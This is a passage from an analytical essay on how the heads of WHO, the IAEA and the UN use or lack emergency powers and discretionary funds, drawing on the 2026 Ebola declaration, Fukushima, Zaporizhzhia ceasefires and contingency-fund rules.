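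All of this assumes that the DRC and Uganda agreed. The second paragraph requires agreement, but WHO's statement mentions only consultation. Both governments very probably did agree, because WHO relies on that paragraph in its statement and thanks them for their frankness. If either government had objected, Tedros would have had to wait up to 48 hours and then hear the committee. The committee met on the Tuesday anyway, so an objection would have delayed the declaration by about two days.

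Tedros was more cautious about the recommendations. Article 15 requires the committee procedure for these, and on 17 May he issued only "WHO advice", which he promised to refine after hearing the experts. The formal temporary recommendations followed on 22 May, three days after the committee met. Much of the content was the same, but the tone was milder. The advice had described border closures as measures with "no basis in science", while the recommendations stated that suspending flights and refusing entry were not recommended "at the time". They also added a request that all states report quarterly on how they were carrying out the recommendations.

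This caution limits the practical importance of the legal argument. Even if the declaration was premature, any defect lasted less than a week, because Tedros had the committee's views by 19 May and relied on them in his decision of 22 May. In that time he presented nothing as a formal recommendation.

Disputes between WHO and a state about the meaning of the Regulations go to the World Health Assembly, which happened to open in Geneva on Monday 18 May. Tedros told the Assembly that he had acted under Article 12, according to allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures*. States had a very good opportunity to contest the declaration there, but little to gain from doing so once the experts had agreed with him.

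### Three months at a time

A declaration stands until the Director-General ends it, after consulting the affected states and the committee. Temporary recommendations expire automatically three months after they are issued, but the Director-General can extend them for up to three months at a time. The executive head who made the measures thus also decides whether to renew them, without a vote by the members.

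When the committee met again on 18 August, nearly 5,000 people had caught Ebola and more than 2,300 had died, according to Xinhua's *WHO warns DRC Ebola epidemic poses high risk of further spread* (2026). Uganda had stopped transmission, but a traveller had carried the virus to France. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that the Director-General accepted the committee's advice that the emergency continued and issued new recommendations on 24 August. When WHO published them, it said they included more detailed guidance for the DRC and a new section on social measures, mass gatherings and movement within the country.

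The committee met for the third time on 17 November. By then there were 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the DRC, and Kenya and Nigeria had reported cases. WHO (2026) announced that the Director-General had maintained the emergency on 18 November and would issue updated recommendations in the coming days. He issued them on 25 November.

The issue dates do not quite meet:

| Recommendations issued | Three months later | Next set issued | Days with none in force |
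|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 22 August | 24 August | 1 or 2 |
| 24 August 2026 | 24 November | 25 November | 0 or 1 |
| 25 November 2026 | 25 February 2027 | | |

The lower figures apply if the recommendations stay in force until the end of the last day. Either way, there was a gap over a weekend in August, unless the Director-General had extended the first set, which WHO's announcements do not mention. WHO issued the new set six days after the August meeting and eight days after the November one. It held both meetings within a week of the expiry date, which left too little time.

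The Director-General declared the emergency on 17 May but issued no temporary recommendations until 22 May. This was possible because the Regulations require the Director-General to issue them but set no deadline.

None of these gaps seems to have done any harm. The emergency continued, so the Director-General could issue new recommendations at any time, and hospitals in Ituri, the worst-affected province, did not stop isolating patients because non-binding advice had lapsed. But if a government had tied its airport exit screening to the WHO recommendations then in force, for a day or two in August its officers would have had no legal basis for taking passengers' temperatures. Late renewal of a binding measure could free people or goods that the measure was meant to hold.

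The rapid declaration did not bring the epidemic under control. "It had a big head start," Tedros told the committee in August. Khabook links the late detection to the cancellation of about 80% of the global health awards made by USAID, the American aid agency. Thousands of community health workers who had helped to spot outbreaks lost their jobs as a result. Tedros acted two days after the Congolese announcement and could not have acted much sooner on what he knew, because his judgement, like the IEA's percentage, depended on data supplied by others.

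### The second Assembly

The members did limit how long the recommendations can last. Under Article 15, recommendations "may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly" after the declaration to which they relate. The Assembly normally meets every May, so recommendations for an emergency declared in October could last about nineteen months.

The declaration of 17 May 2026 came one day before an Assembly opened. If the limit is read literally, that Assembly was the first after the declaration and the one in May 2027 will be the second, so the recommendations can last only about a year. The set of 25 November runs until late February 2027, and one more three-month renewal would take it to late May, about when the limit applies.

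If Tedros had waited for the committee and declared the emergency on 19 May, the 2026 Assembly would already have been in session. The first Assembly to open after the declaration would then have been the 2027 one, and the limit would have fallen in May 2028. By acting two days earlier, he may have lost a year of renewals. It is hard to believe anyone intended this. The limit presumably exists to give members time to consider the matter at a proper meeting, and they have little chance to do so at an Assembly that opens the next morning with its agenda already settled. A lawyer could argue on that ground that the 2026 Assembly should not count, but the text only says "after". It also does not specify whether the recommendations end when the second Assembly opens or when it closes.

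Practice suggests that WHO will extend temporary recommendations past this limit. The Director-General declared an emergency over polio on 5 May 2014, two weeks before that year's Assembly, so the limit fell at the second Assembly, in May 2015. Yet the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* reports that the Director-General extended the recommendations again after the committee's 45th meeting, in May 2026, eleven years past the limit. The recommendations on COVID-19 also outlasted their second Assembly. Treating every finding that the emergency continues as a new determination, which restarts the count, could justify these extensions, but the limit would then almost never apply, because the Director-General makes such a finding at almost every renewal.

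A more orderly way to continue is for the Director-General to replace temporary recommendations with standing ones, which are also non-binding but have no three-month limit. He has to consult a separate group of experts, the Review Committee, and submit the standing recommendations to the next Assembly for its consideration. The mechanism went unused for many years. ASIL (2024), the American Society of International Law, discusses its first use, in 2023 for COVID-19. If the Ebola epidemic lasts into the summer of 2027, issuing standing recommendations would comply with the time limit on temporary ones, and the members would at least see the text.

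### Experts in place of members

The committee's agreement on 19 May was not ex post ratification, because the committee is not a governing body and its view had no legal effect. Member states had no vote at any stage, because the Regulations gave them nothing to decide. The difficulty of convening them could explain this in most crises, but not in May 2026, when delegates from nearly every member state were in Geneva the day after the declaration.

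There are good reasons to leave the confirmation to experts. Whether a disease is likely to cross borders is largely a question of fact, and trade, tourism and old quarrels would influence a vote among governments. Sweden's failed request to the IEA in 1979 illustrates this risk. As Opinio Juris points out, the IHR committee may consider only the legal criteria for an emergency, so its members should not consider how a declaration would affect their own countries' exports. Since the recommendations are not binding, states can refuse to follow them.

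The experts have also given unwelcome advice. They advised against a declaration three times before July 2019, split evenly in January 2020 and mostly opposed the mpox declaration in 2022. This record shows that they do not merely do what the Director-General wants. But it also supports letting him act first, because the committee's usual mistake, if it was one, was to wait. With Bundibugyo virus, the declaration did not have to wait two days for a meeting.

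But committees had shown that independence only before a Director-General had acted. In May 2026 the experts met two days after the Director-General had declared an emergency, when governments had already begun to respond. To disagree, they would have had to publicly contradict the person who had chosen them, and perhaps slow aid to a region where people were dying. They may well have agreed simply because he was right, as the later course of the epidemic suggests he was. Still, one agreement in a strong case is little evidence of what a committee would do if a Director-General had declared an emergency too soon.

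The experts are also not allowed to consider the loss to Congolese and Ugandan trade, the effect on other aid programmes, or the risk that false alarms will lead people to ignore later warnings, though governments have a legitimate say in all three. The Regulations give the affected states some protection. These states are consulted and can nominate an expert, address the committee and propose that the emergency end, while other members can only complain at the Assembly.

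The members could have changed this when they amended the Regulations in 2024. They created a committee of all the participating states, but made it "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and required it to meet just once every two years. It has no power to confirm or cancel a declaration. Leaving the decision to the Director-General is reasonable as long as he or she mainly issues advice. If an act bound the members or disposed of something they owned, approval by a panel that the executive head had picked would be a poor substitute for the members' own approval.

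## Acting without a written emergency power: the IAEA at Fukushima and Zaporizhzhia

The head of the WHO can declare a health emergency, but no treaty lets the Director General of the IAEA declare a nuclear one. Nor does any treaty let him order a reactor to shut down, or send experts to a damaged plant unless the government asks for them. Two Directors General have had to act in nuclear crises anyway. Yukiya Amano held the post when three reactors melted down at Fukushima in March 2011, and Rafael Grossi has held it throughout Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, which began in March 2022.

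### What the Statute and two conventions allow

The IAEA's Statute describes the Director General as the agency's "chief administrative officer". The Board of Governors appoints him for four years, with the approval of the General Conference, and controls his work. The agency writes safety standards, but these apply automatically only to its own operations and to projects that use materials, services or information it has supplied. They apply to anything else on a state's territory only if the state asks. The agency must respect the sovereign rights of states. Each member should give it whatever information would be helpful "in the judgement of the member", so the Statute allows a government to withhold embarrassing information.

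The IAEA's members added two conventions in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, which the Soviet government had kept from the public for nearly three days. Under the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a state must report an accident that may send radiation across a border. The agency must immediately pass the report on to its members and any other state that may be affected. Under the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, a state can ask for help, and the agency coordinates the offers. The state that asked directs the helpers on its territory.

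Neither convention lets the Director General order anything. If a government reports nothing and asks for nothing, his formal role hardly begins.

### Fukushima, 11 to 21 March 2011

The earthquake struck Japan at 05:46 UTC on 11 March 2011. According to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011), the agency's emergency centre learned of it from the agency's seismic centre about an hour and a half later. By 08:30 the agency had offered Japan its "Good Offices", meaning direct support and help in coordinating aid from other countries. In its first bulletin, the agency relayed a Japanese report that the four nearest nuclear plants had shut down safely.

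At 19:30 UTC the agency reported that Fukushima Daiichi had lost outside power and that the tsunami had disabled its backup generators. This had happened nearly thirteen hours earlier. At 21:10 it relayed a report from the Japanese authorities that water still covered the fuel in the three reactors that had been running. Later analyses found that the water in Unit 1 had dropped below the fuel the previous evening, Japanese time, and that the fuel was already melting.

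On Saturday an explosion wrecked the Unit 1 building. The operator told the Japanese regulator at 07:30 Vienna time, but the IAEA (2011) published its bulletin about six hours later. Japan rated the accident at level 4 on a scale that runs to 7, and the agency published that rating because the country where an accident happens assigns it. Japan raised it to 7 a month later. In a video statement on Saturday evening, Amano described two tasks for the agency, exchanging verified official information among governments and coordinating help if Japan asked for it.

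By Monday 14 March, the IAEA reported, Japan had asked for expert missions, and Amano and his staff began to brief member states daily. On Tuesday Japan specified that it wanted help with environmental monitoring and the health effects of radiation. By then the agency was under attack in the press. Borger (2011), in *UN's nuclear watchdog IAEA under fire over response to Japanese disaster*, reported accusations that the IAEA had ignored the lessons of Chernobyl and let companies cut corners at Fukushima. The article also noted that Amano was a Japanese diplomat who had won the post after energetic lobbying by Tokyo.

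Members of the Board were also complaining, mainly that information from Japan was arriving slowly and lacked detail. On Wednesday Amano announced that he would fly to Tokyo, and the IAEA (2011) quoted him as saying he would ask the Board to meet on his return. According to Westall and Dahl's *IAEA chief heading to Japan to face nuclear crisis*, he told reporters that receiving facts by email was different from "sitting down with them".

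Amano left on Thursday 17 March with four radiation experts. In Tokyo he met the prime minister, two other ministers, the regulator and the plant's operator. The prime minister promised more openness. Japan also agreed to let two agency liaison officers work with its regulator around the clock and to send a senior official from the regulator to Vienna to brief the members. The agency's team took readings in Tokyo and nearby prefectures (IAEA, 2011) and soon sent back measurements from places close to the plant. These were among the first figures the agency had collected itself.

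The Board met on Monday 21 March, ten days after the accident. In the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to Board of Governors* (2011), Amano gave the conventions as his legal basis. He said they had guided the agency's work by requiring it to exchange official information and to coordinate assistance on request. "But we have done more," he added, and described the trip. He cited no article for the additional work and hardly needed one, because Japan had agreed to all of it. The Board's chairman, Parvez, reported in *Press Statement by Chairman of Board of Governors* (2011) that the Board had stressed the agency's role in coordinating help and welcomed its cooperation with other organizations. The statement mentions no vote. The Board gave Amano political support but did not formally ratify his actions.

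### Whether the agency could have said more

Amano argued that critics had misunderstood the IAEA's role. He told the Board that the agency was not a "nuclear safety watchdog" and that each state was responsible for safety. TerraDaily's *UN atomic watchdog under fire over role in Japan crisis* reported that he and his aides repeatedly pointed to their narrow mandate.

The defence is convincing as far as the reactors are concerned. The fuel in Unit 1 was melting within hours, before any outsider could have reached the site, so a power to give orders from Vienna would have changed very little. The defence is weaker on information, because the conventions required the agency to pass on what Japan reported but did not prevent Amano from adding his own assessment. Other governments did not wait for his assessment before acting. On 16 March the United States advised its citizens to move at least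 80 kilometres from the plant, four times the radius of Japan's evacuation zone.

On 30 March the agency finally made a public assessment of its own. It announced that radiation in Iitate, a village about 40 kilometres from the plant, exceeded one of its criteria for evacuation, and that it had advised Japan to assess the situation carefully. The Japanese government at first saw no need to move people, but in April it told the residents to leave. The announcement put the government under public pressure, although the agency had no legal power to compel it. It may not have been decisive, because Japan also had its own measurements.

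In June, at a ministerial conference in Vienna, Amano went further and asked for UN experts to carry out random reviews of nuclear power stations and for every country to assess the risks at its reactors within eighteen months, according to BBC's *Nuclear watchdog wants new safety checks after Fukushima*. The Board approved an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety on 13 September, and the General Conference endorsed it nine days later. The plan did not include the random reviews and only "strongly encouraged" states to host reviews voluntarily.

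However, the plan did change the agency's role in an emergency. The secretariat was to give members and the public its own analysis of the available information and a forecast of how the accident might develop. Members thus accepted a power that only required the agency to analyse and publish, after rejecting one that would have given it authority inside their plants. In March 2012, Amano (2012), in *Press Conference with IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*, said that work on the plan was progressing well. The agency's full report on the Fukushima accident followed in 2015.

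### Seven pillars and a convoy across the front line

Zaporizhzhia is Europe's largest nuclear plant, with six reactors. Russian forces seized it in the first weeks of the February 2022 invasion, and each side has since accused the other of endangering it, according to Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026). The reactors no longer generate electricity, but the plant still needs power to cool the fuel.

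On 2 March 2022, two days before the plant fell, Grossi told a special meeting of the Board that seven conditions must hold at any nuclear site in a war. He calls them the seven pillars:

1. the reactors, fuel ponds and waste stores stay physically intact;
2. the safety and security systems work at all times;
3. the staff can do their jobs and make decisions without undue pressure;
4. the site has secure power from the outside grid;
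5. supplies and transport can reach the site;
6. radiation monitoring and emergency arrangements work;
7. the site can communicate reliably with the regulator.

The pillars restate for wartime what the agency's standards already recommended in peacetime. Grossi could announce them without asking anyone, but getting the two armies to respect them was harder. He met the Russian and Ukrainian foreign ministers in Antalya, Turkey, on 10 March, and left without a signed commitment from either.

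A visit to the plant took almost six months to arrange. Grossi needed the agreement of both Ukraine, the lawful host, and Russia, which controlled the plant. In June Energoatom, the Ukrainian company that owns the plant, publicly denied that Ukraine had invited him and said that a visit would lend legitimacy to the occupation. Ukraine later accepted a mission on condition that it came through Ukrainian-held territory. On 1 September Grossi crossed the front line with a team of experts, despite shelling along the route. He left after a few hours, and two of the experts stayed on permanently.

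The agency has kept people there ever since, and World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that it has teams at nuclear plants across Ukraine. Grossi therefore had a source of information that did not depend on the operator's press releases, which Amano lacked in the first week at Fukushima. But the occupiers have repeatedly kept the team out of parts of the site, and each change of staff needs safe passage from both armies. In early 2025 a rotation went through Russian-held territory, over Ukraine's protest.

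Grossi next proposed a protection zone around the plant. He negotiated from September 2022 into the following spring but could not get an agreement. On 30 May 2023 he took a reduced version, consisting of five principles, to the UN Security Council. The first four were that nobody should attack the plant or attack from it; that nobody should use it to store heavy weapons or to base troops who could attack from it; that nobody should put its outside power at risk; and that everyone should protect the equipment essential to its safety. The fifth was that nobody should undermine the other four. Russia's ambassador said his country was already acting in this way, and Ukraine's said the Russians also had to leave the plant. The Council did not vote on the principles.

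### Nine ceasefires for power lines

The principle on outside power has been poorly upheld. The plant had ten power lines before the war and two by December 2025, according to the IAEA's *Update 335*. When both fail, the plant runs its cooling pumps on diesel generators. Repair crews cannot reach the broken lines while the two armies are firing across them.

Since October 2025 Grossi has dealt with this by arranging small truces. In January 2026, after military activity had cut a backup line, the agency picked a spot about 10 kilometres from the switchyard of a neighbouring power station and asked Russia and Ukraine to stop fighting there while Ukrainian technicians made repairs (IAEA, *Update 336*). Both agreed, and a team left Vienna for the front line (IAEA, *Update 337*). The crews may have to clear mines before starting, and agency staff watch the work.

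A fifth truce began on 27 February (IAEA's *Update 342*). A seventh truce, in September, ended an 18-day blackout, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026).

The latest blackout began early on 25 November 2026, when the last working line failed, reportedly because of military activity. The plant turned off its heating and shut down two of its four running generators to save fuel, and the agency estimated the remaining diesel would last more than ten days. On 1 December the plant reported a delivery of 100 tonnes of diesel, reportedly the first since March. The ninth ceasefire took effect at 6 a.m. on 5 December. Alexey Likhachev, head of the Russian nuclear corporation Rosatom, said its operators were working with Ukrainian specialists, according to Xinhua's *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear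 plant* (2026). Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) reported that crews completed the crucial repairs the same day.

This cooperation between two armies at war is remarkable, but it has not made the power supply safer. The truce of October 2025 ended the plant's tenth complete loss of outside power in more than three and a half years of war. Eighteen more followed in the next thirteen months, bringing the total to 28 with the November blackout. Damage outside the truce area can also keep a repaired line out of service. Technicians finished repairing the main line in June 2026 after months of ceasefire talks, but it could not carry power because a substation 100 kilometres away was damaged, according to World Nuclear News' *Substation damage delaying operation of repaired Zaporizhzhia power line, says IAEA* (2026).

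| Grossi's act | Legal footing | Whose consent he needed | What the members did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven pillars, March 2022 | The agency's non-binding safety standards | Nobody's to announce them, both armies' to make them work | The Board deplored Russia's actions the next day, by 26 votes to 2 |
| Mission to the plant, September 2022 | Ukraine's requests for help, and its agreement to let the agency check nuclear material | Ukraine's as the lawful host, Russia's as the occupier | Two weeks later the Board called on Russia to end all actions at the plant, by 26 votes to 2 |
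| Five principles, May 2023 | The agency's duty under the Statute to notify the Security Council of matters within the Council's competence | Nobody's to announce them, both armies' to make them work | The Security Council discussed them without a vote |
| Local ceasefires, from October 2025 | No specific article; Grossi cites the shared aim of preventing an accident | Both states', every time | Grossi reports to the Board and carries on |

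The ceasefires have the weakest legal basis. The Statute lets the agency act as an intermediary when one member supplies services or equipment to another. Arranging a truce goes well beyond that, so the power to do it would have to be implied. Nobody has had much reason to challenge it, since the two states with the most at stake agreed each time. On 7 September 2026 Grossi told the Board that both sides had "engaged constructively", according to World Nuclear News' *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026).

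Later that month, 63 member states voted for an IAEA resolution that called for the plant to be demilitarized and returned to Ukrainian control, as UNN reported in *Резолюцию по ядерной безопасности Украины поддержали 63 страны* (2026). Grossi cannot bring about either change.

### Article 99: a written power to raise the alarm

The UN Secretary-General has one written crisis power. Article 99 of the UN Charter lets him bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security. Because the condition is his own opinion, no member can argue that it was not met. The Council's rules of procedure then require its president to call a meeting, but the Secretary-General cannot make the Council decide anything.

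When a Secretary-General invokes Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Security Council's response depends on what its members want. Dag Hammarskjöld used the article on 13 July 1960, after the army of the newly independent Congo mutinied and Belgian troops intervened. The Council met that night and authorized him to organize military assistance, and the first UN troops landed two days later. António Guterres invoked it over Gaza on 6 December 2023. The Council met on 8 December, and thirteen of its fifteen members voted for a ceasefire resolution, but the United States vetoed it.

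In practice, the head of the IAEA can do much the same without an equivalent of Article 99. Amano asked the Board to meet and it met, and alerting the Board to urgent facts is already part of the job. A written power matters most when members do not want to hear the warning. A powerful government may resent a Secretary-General who invokes Article 99, but it cannot say that he exceeded his authority. Amano would have had no comparable protection if he had said in the first week that Japan's account of the accident was too optimistic, so an official in his position would understandably keep to verified information.

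### Initiative and permission

The ceasefires are the best evidence for leaving a head's powers general. The drafters of the Statute in the 1950s would never have listed a truce around a 330-kilovolt line among the permitted acts, and a closed list would have given either army a legal excuse to refuse. Asking the Board for a mandate each time might have been worse. Grossi had to bargain with Russia, which the Board's resolutions blamed, and a mandate drafted by the same majority could easily have been unacceptable to Moscow. His vague authority allowed him to negotiate with Russia while the Board condemned the occupation.

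The Statute was the same in all of these episodes, however, so it cannot explain why some attempts worked and others failed. Grossi's own initiative explains part of the difference. He had no duty to lead a convoy past shellfire, and a more cautious Director General could have stayed in Vienna and issued statements. But Grossi worked just as hard on the protection zone and the Antalya talks, which failed, as on the power lines. The outcome seems to have depended on what he asked for. A zone would have restricted Russia's use of the plant for as long as the war lasted, whereas a truce requires both armies to stop fighting for only a few days on a small stretch of front, and neither wants an accident.

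The wait for permission was also tolerable only because the danger at Zaporizhzhia grew slowly. All six reactors there are in cold shutdown, so the operators have days or weeks to restore power. At Fukushima the reactors had been running when the earthquake struck, and the operators had only hours, which would have been too little time for a Director General who first needed two enemies to agree.

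A head who works by permission is also open to influence from those who grant it. On 16 November 2026 Grossi proposed to the Board, in a note, that a Russian official, Alexey Ferapontov, become one of his deputies. Ukraine, which has sanctioned Ferapontov, called the appointment "categorically unacceptable", according to Associated Press' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint Russian official to senior post* (2026). Grossi is also a candidate for UN Secretary-General, and Russia and the other permanent members of the Security Council can veto any candidate for that post. Reuters' *Two Veto-Wielding Powers Reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN Chief in Poll* (2026) reports that he received three votes against him in a November poll. There is no evidence that either matter has affected how he deals with the plant, and the same note proposed an American for another senior post. But the members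 have no rule for judging how he conducts the talks, so a suspicious government can rely only on its impression of him.

A written emergency power could have helped the Director General assess the danger and publish the result, the one kind of act that a head can complete alone. It would not have solved most of the other problems, such as the Russian army's presence at Zaporizhzhia or the inaccurate water gauges at Fukushima. The members wrote the task of assessing and publishing into the Action Plan six months after the Fukushima accident, though it would have been most useful in the first week. They have written nothing similar about brokering truces. If Grossi leaves for New York, the next Director General will inherit nine precedents that Russia and Ukraine are not bound to follow.

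## Money the executive head can spend without asking

Arranging a truce costs little beyond staff time and travel, but an epidemic response needs aircraft, laboratories, protective suits and salaries. An executive head with full authority but no cash can provide very little of that. Members can therefore let the head judge what counts as an emergency and limit how much the head can spend, so that they lose only a limited amount of money if the judgement is wrong.

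The 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa showed WHO how much ready cash matters. WHO appealed for money on 27 March and again on 10 April. Donors gave about $7 million but tied most of it to particular uses, and processing rules kept WHO from using the money until 5 June, ten weeks after the first appeal. WHO's *2014 Ebola virus disease outbreak and follow-up to the special session* (2015) also lists the reserves WHO had at the time. One emergency fund dated from 1954, and nobody had drawn on it since 1977. Another, set up for the 2009 influenza pandemic, held $86,000 at the end of 2014.

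In May 2015 the World Health Assembly agreed to a $100 million Contingency Fund for Emergencies, at first as a two-year pilot, according to the United Nations' *UN health agency governing body ends session agreeing ‘landmark’ reforms*. WHO's constitution had provided for an emergency fund controlled by the Executive Board, but the draft decision that WHO put before the Assembly gave control of the new fund to the Director-General, "with disbursement at his or her discretion". The Director-General can spend the money without declaring a PHEIC. WHO grades emergencies internally, and the 2015 report proposed using the grade as the trigger so that WHO could release money without waiting for an Emergency Committee.

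### Who can release how much

The UN's humanitarian chief, the Emergency Relief Coordinator, controls the larger Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), which gives money to WHO and other UN agencies. The World Food Programme (WFP) has its own Immediate Response Account. For such spending, the UN Secretary-General relies on a resolution that the General Assembly renews for each budget period.

| Source of money | Who releases it | Ceiling | Time allowed | Who receives a report | How it is refilled |
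|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO contingency fund | An assistant director-general or delegate up to $500,000; the head of the emergencies programme above that | $50,000 for an event WHO has not graded; none for a graded one | 3 months, exceptionally 6 | World Health Assembly | Donations, and repayment from later appeals |
| CERF | Emergency Relief Coordinator | Originally $30 million for one crisis, as a norm | 6 months for a rapid-response grant | UN General Assembly | Donations |
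| WFP Immediate Response Account | WFP Executive Director | A limited emergency operation above $50 million also needs the agreement of the FAO's head | 6 months at first for such an operation | WFP Executive Board | Donations, and repayment from later contributions |
| UN unforeseen expenses | UN Secretary-General | $8 million a year alone, for peace and security; more with consent | The budget year | An advisory committee and the General Assembly | Members' compulsory dues |

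WFP's rule is unusual because the second signature comes from another organization's executive head instead of the members. This is quick and involves someone with no stake in defending WFP's first judgement, but it leaves governments out of the decision.

WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies*, a chapter of its staff manual, sets out the rules for the fund. Its thresholds mainly determine who signs. Once WHO has graded an emergency, officials can request any amount, so the practical limit is the fund's balance that day. Anything above $50,000 for one event is a loan, and the official who requests it must launch an appeal to donors at the same time. The fund is thus meant to cover the weeks before other money arrives and then be repaid.

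### Rising levels of consent at the United Nations

The negotiated text of the UN General Assembly's *Unforeseen and extraordinary expenses for 2025* (2024) allowed the Secretary-General to commit up to $8 million in 2025 on his own certification that the expense related to peace and security. Above that amount, he needed the prior agreement of the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, whose members the Assembly appoints. If a single Security Council decision required more than $10 million, the matter had to go to the Assembly, and the Secretary-General had to call a session if none was under way.

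Suppose the Security Council sends observers on a mission in February at a cost of $6 million. The Secretary-General can approve that spending alone, which leaves him $2 million for the rest of the year. A second mission in June costs $5 million, so he needs the committee's agreement. A third, in September, costs $30 million and needs the Assembly's agreement. At each step more people must agree because more money is at stake, and nobody has to argue about whether the situation is a real emergency.

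The same text included small allowances for other officers. For example, the President of the International Court of Justice could certify up to $25,000 for witnesses and experts. The Secretary-General also had $500,000 for security measures.

The UN General Assembly has used much the same opening wording since at least its *Unforeseen and extraordinary expenses for the biennium 2006-2007* (2005). Its *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth Committee)* records that the Assembly adopted the resolution for 2026 without a vote on 30 December 2025. Members evidently find it easier to agree on a sum than to define the Secretary-General's crisis powers.

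Even when the Secretary-General has permission to commit money, the cash must come from the Working Capital Fund, which members have set at $250 million for 2026 in the UN General Assembly's *Фонд оборотных средств на 2026 год* (2025). The Secretary-General can draw on the fund for unforeseen expenses, but also to pay ordinary bills until members' dues come in. Members who pay late therefore reduce the cash available for emergencies, even if they never vote against emergency spending. By December 2025 members owed about $1.586 billion, more than six times the size of the fund, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025). Only 145 of the 193 members had paid that year's dues in full.

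Another budget rule made this worse by requiring the UN to credit unspent money back to its members, including money it had not spent because members had never paid it in. Officials warned that this would cost about $1.3 billion in 2027. In June 2026 the Assembly's budget committee agreed to a four-year trial of returning only credits backed by cash, the United Nations reported.

### The first weeks of the 2026 Ebola response

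WHO released its first $500,000 on 15 May 2026, two days before Director-General Tedros declared the emergency. WHO's *Allocations* dates the second release, of $3.4 million, to 19 May. Under the manual, the head of the emergencies programme approves sums of that size, but according to WHO, Tedros said on 20 May that he had approved the release himself. He could presumably do this because the fund is under his authority.

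On 22 May, Tom Fletcher, the Emergency Relief Coordinator, allocated up to $60 million from the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours, according to GhanaWeb's *UN allocates $60 million to contain ebola outbreak in DRC* (2026). That is twice the old norm of $30 million for one crisis, so the norm evidently does not bind him now, if it ever did. The European Commission's *EU allocates €15 million in humanitarian assistance in response to Ebola outbreak* (2026) is dated the same day.

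| Date in 2026 | Amount | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | $500,000 | WHO official, under the fast-track limit |
| 19 May | $3.4 million | WHO Director-General |
| 22 May | Up to $60 million | UN Emergency Relief Coordinator |
| 22 May | €15 million | European Commission |
| 29 May (announced) | Up to $220.6 million | Board of the Pandemic Fund |

The Pandemic Fund (last row), which finances countries' defences against pandemics, needed an extraordinary board meeting to start its emergency procedures, according to its *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026). It announced the decision twelve days after the declaration, compared with five for CERF, but made more than three times as much money available. A week's delay for a board vote seems reasonable for a sum that large, provided somebody else can fund the first week.

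The $3.9 million and the $60 million can't be added together and counted as new money, because CERF money may have repaid what WHO borrowed from its own emergency fund. WHO can use its share of a CERF grant this way, and the manual allows staff to backdate the start of a CERF project by up to six weeks for this purpose, though not to before the emergency began.

Reporting afterwards is slower. If WHO's Ebola award ended after the usual three months, in mid-August, staff had to submit an interim financial report three weeks later, a narrative report within a month and a final financial report in mid-November. These reports go to officials inside WHO. Member states get the audited annual accounts, and those for 2026 should reach the Assembly in May 2027, a year after the spending. WHO also publishes a yearly report on the fund. The 2025 report appeared on 26 May 2026, eight days after the 2026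 Assembly opened.

The manual calls for narrative reports with high-resolution photos and human-interest stories, because WHO uses the reports to raise money. An official who knows that a report will go into a brochure has little reason to dwell on problems such as late supplies. Members can see from the accounts where the $3.9 million went, but they would probably need an outside inquiry to learn whether it was well spent.

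The UN's own reporting timetable is even longer. The Secretary-General was to report his 2025 commitments to the Assembly at the session that opened in September 2026, so members might have waited twenty months to learn of an expense from January 2025.

### A fund with very little in it

When the 2026 outbreak began, WHO's fund held under $20 million, a historic low, according to *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). Maria Van Kerkhove, a senior WHO official, called the balance "dangerously low" that week. The fund's $100 million target was meant to cover up to five serious emergencies at once for six months each, so at that rate $20 million would cover one.

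WHO released $51.5 million from the fund in 2024 and $29.6 million in 2025. According to WHO, new contributions in those years were $22.0 million and $10.6 million. Releases therefore exceeded contributions by $48.5 million over the two years, and repayments from appeals did not make up the difference. The fund recovers its loans only if donors give to the appeals, and in May 2026 WHO's emergency operations were $553 million short.

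Refilling the fund also depends on very few governments. Only 28 states contributed between 2015 and 2025. Germany provided 39% of the total, and Germany, the United States and Japan together provided 63%. The United States gave its entire $50 million in one year and has since withdrawn from WHO. Germany's contribution fell from $10.6 million in 2024 to $110,081 in 2025. There is no sign that Germany was objecting to how WHO had used the money, but a donor that did object could cut its contribution in the same way without persuading any other member.

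Donations picked up again once Ebola was in the news. Donors had given $5.9 million for 2026 by 18 May, the day after the declaration, and $19.5 million by 16 November, according to WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)*. Norway gave the most, about $5.4 million. Madhyamam's *UN releases 60 million emergency fund to fight Ebola outbreak in Congo* reports the first releases and Norway's announcement of its gift soon afterwards. Another $2 million came from an anonymous contributor. Accepting anonymous gifts seems a poor idea for a fund that one person can spend at discretion, since members cannot tell whether the donor has an interest in where the money goes.

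CERF is much bigger but is also short of money. It expected about $400 million in 2025, its lowest income in a decade and well short of its $1 billion target (CERF, 2025). In December 2025, forty donors pledged just over $300 million for 2026 (CERF). The full Ebola allocation would use a fifth of the pledged amount.

Compulsory dues would solve most of this problem. WHO considered them in 2015 but dropped the idea after consultations showed that members would find it very hard to agree. Members may have been more concerned with avoiding the expense than with keeping control, but they kept control too. The Director-General has discretion over how to spend the fund, but members still decide whether to put any money in it.

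### Small releases and large bills

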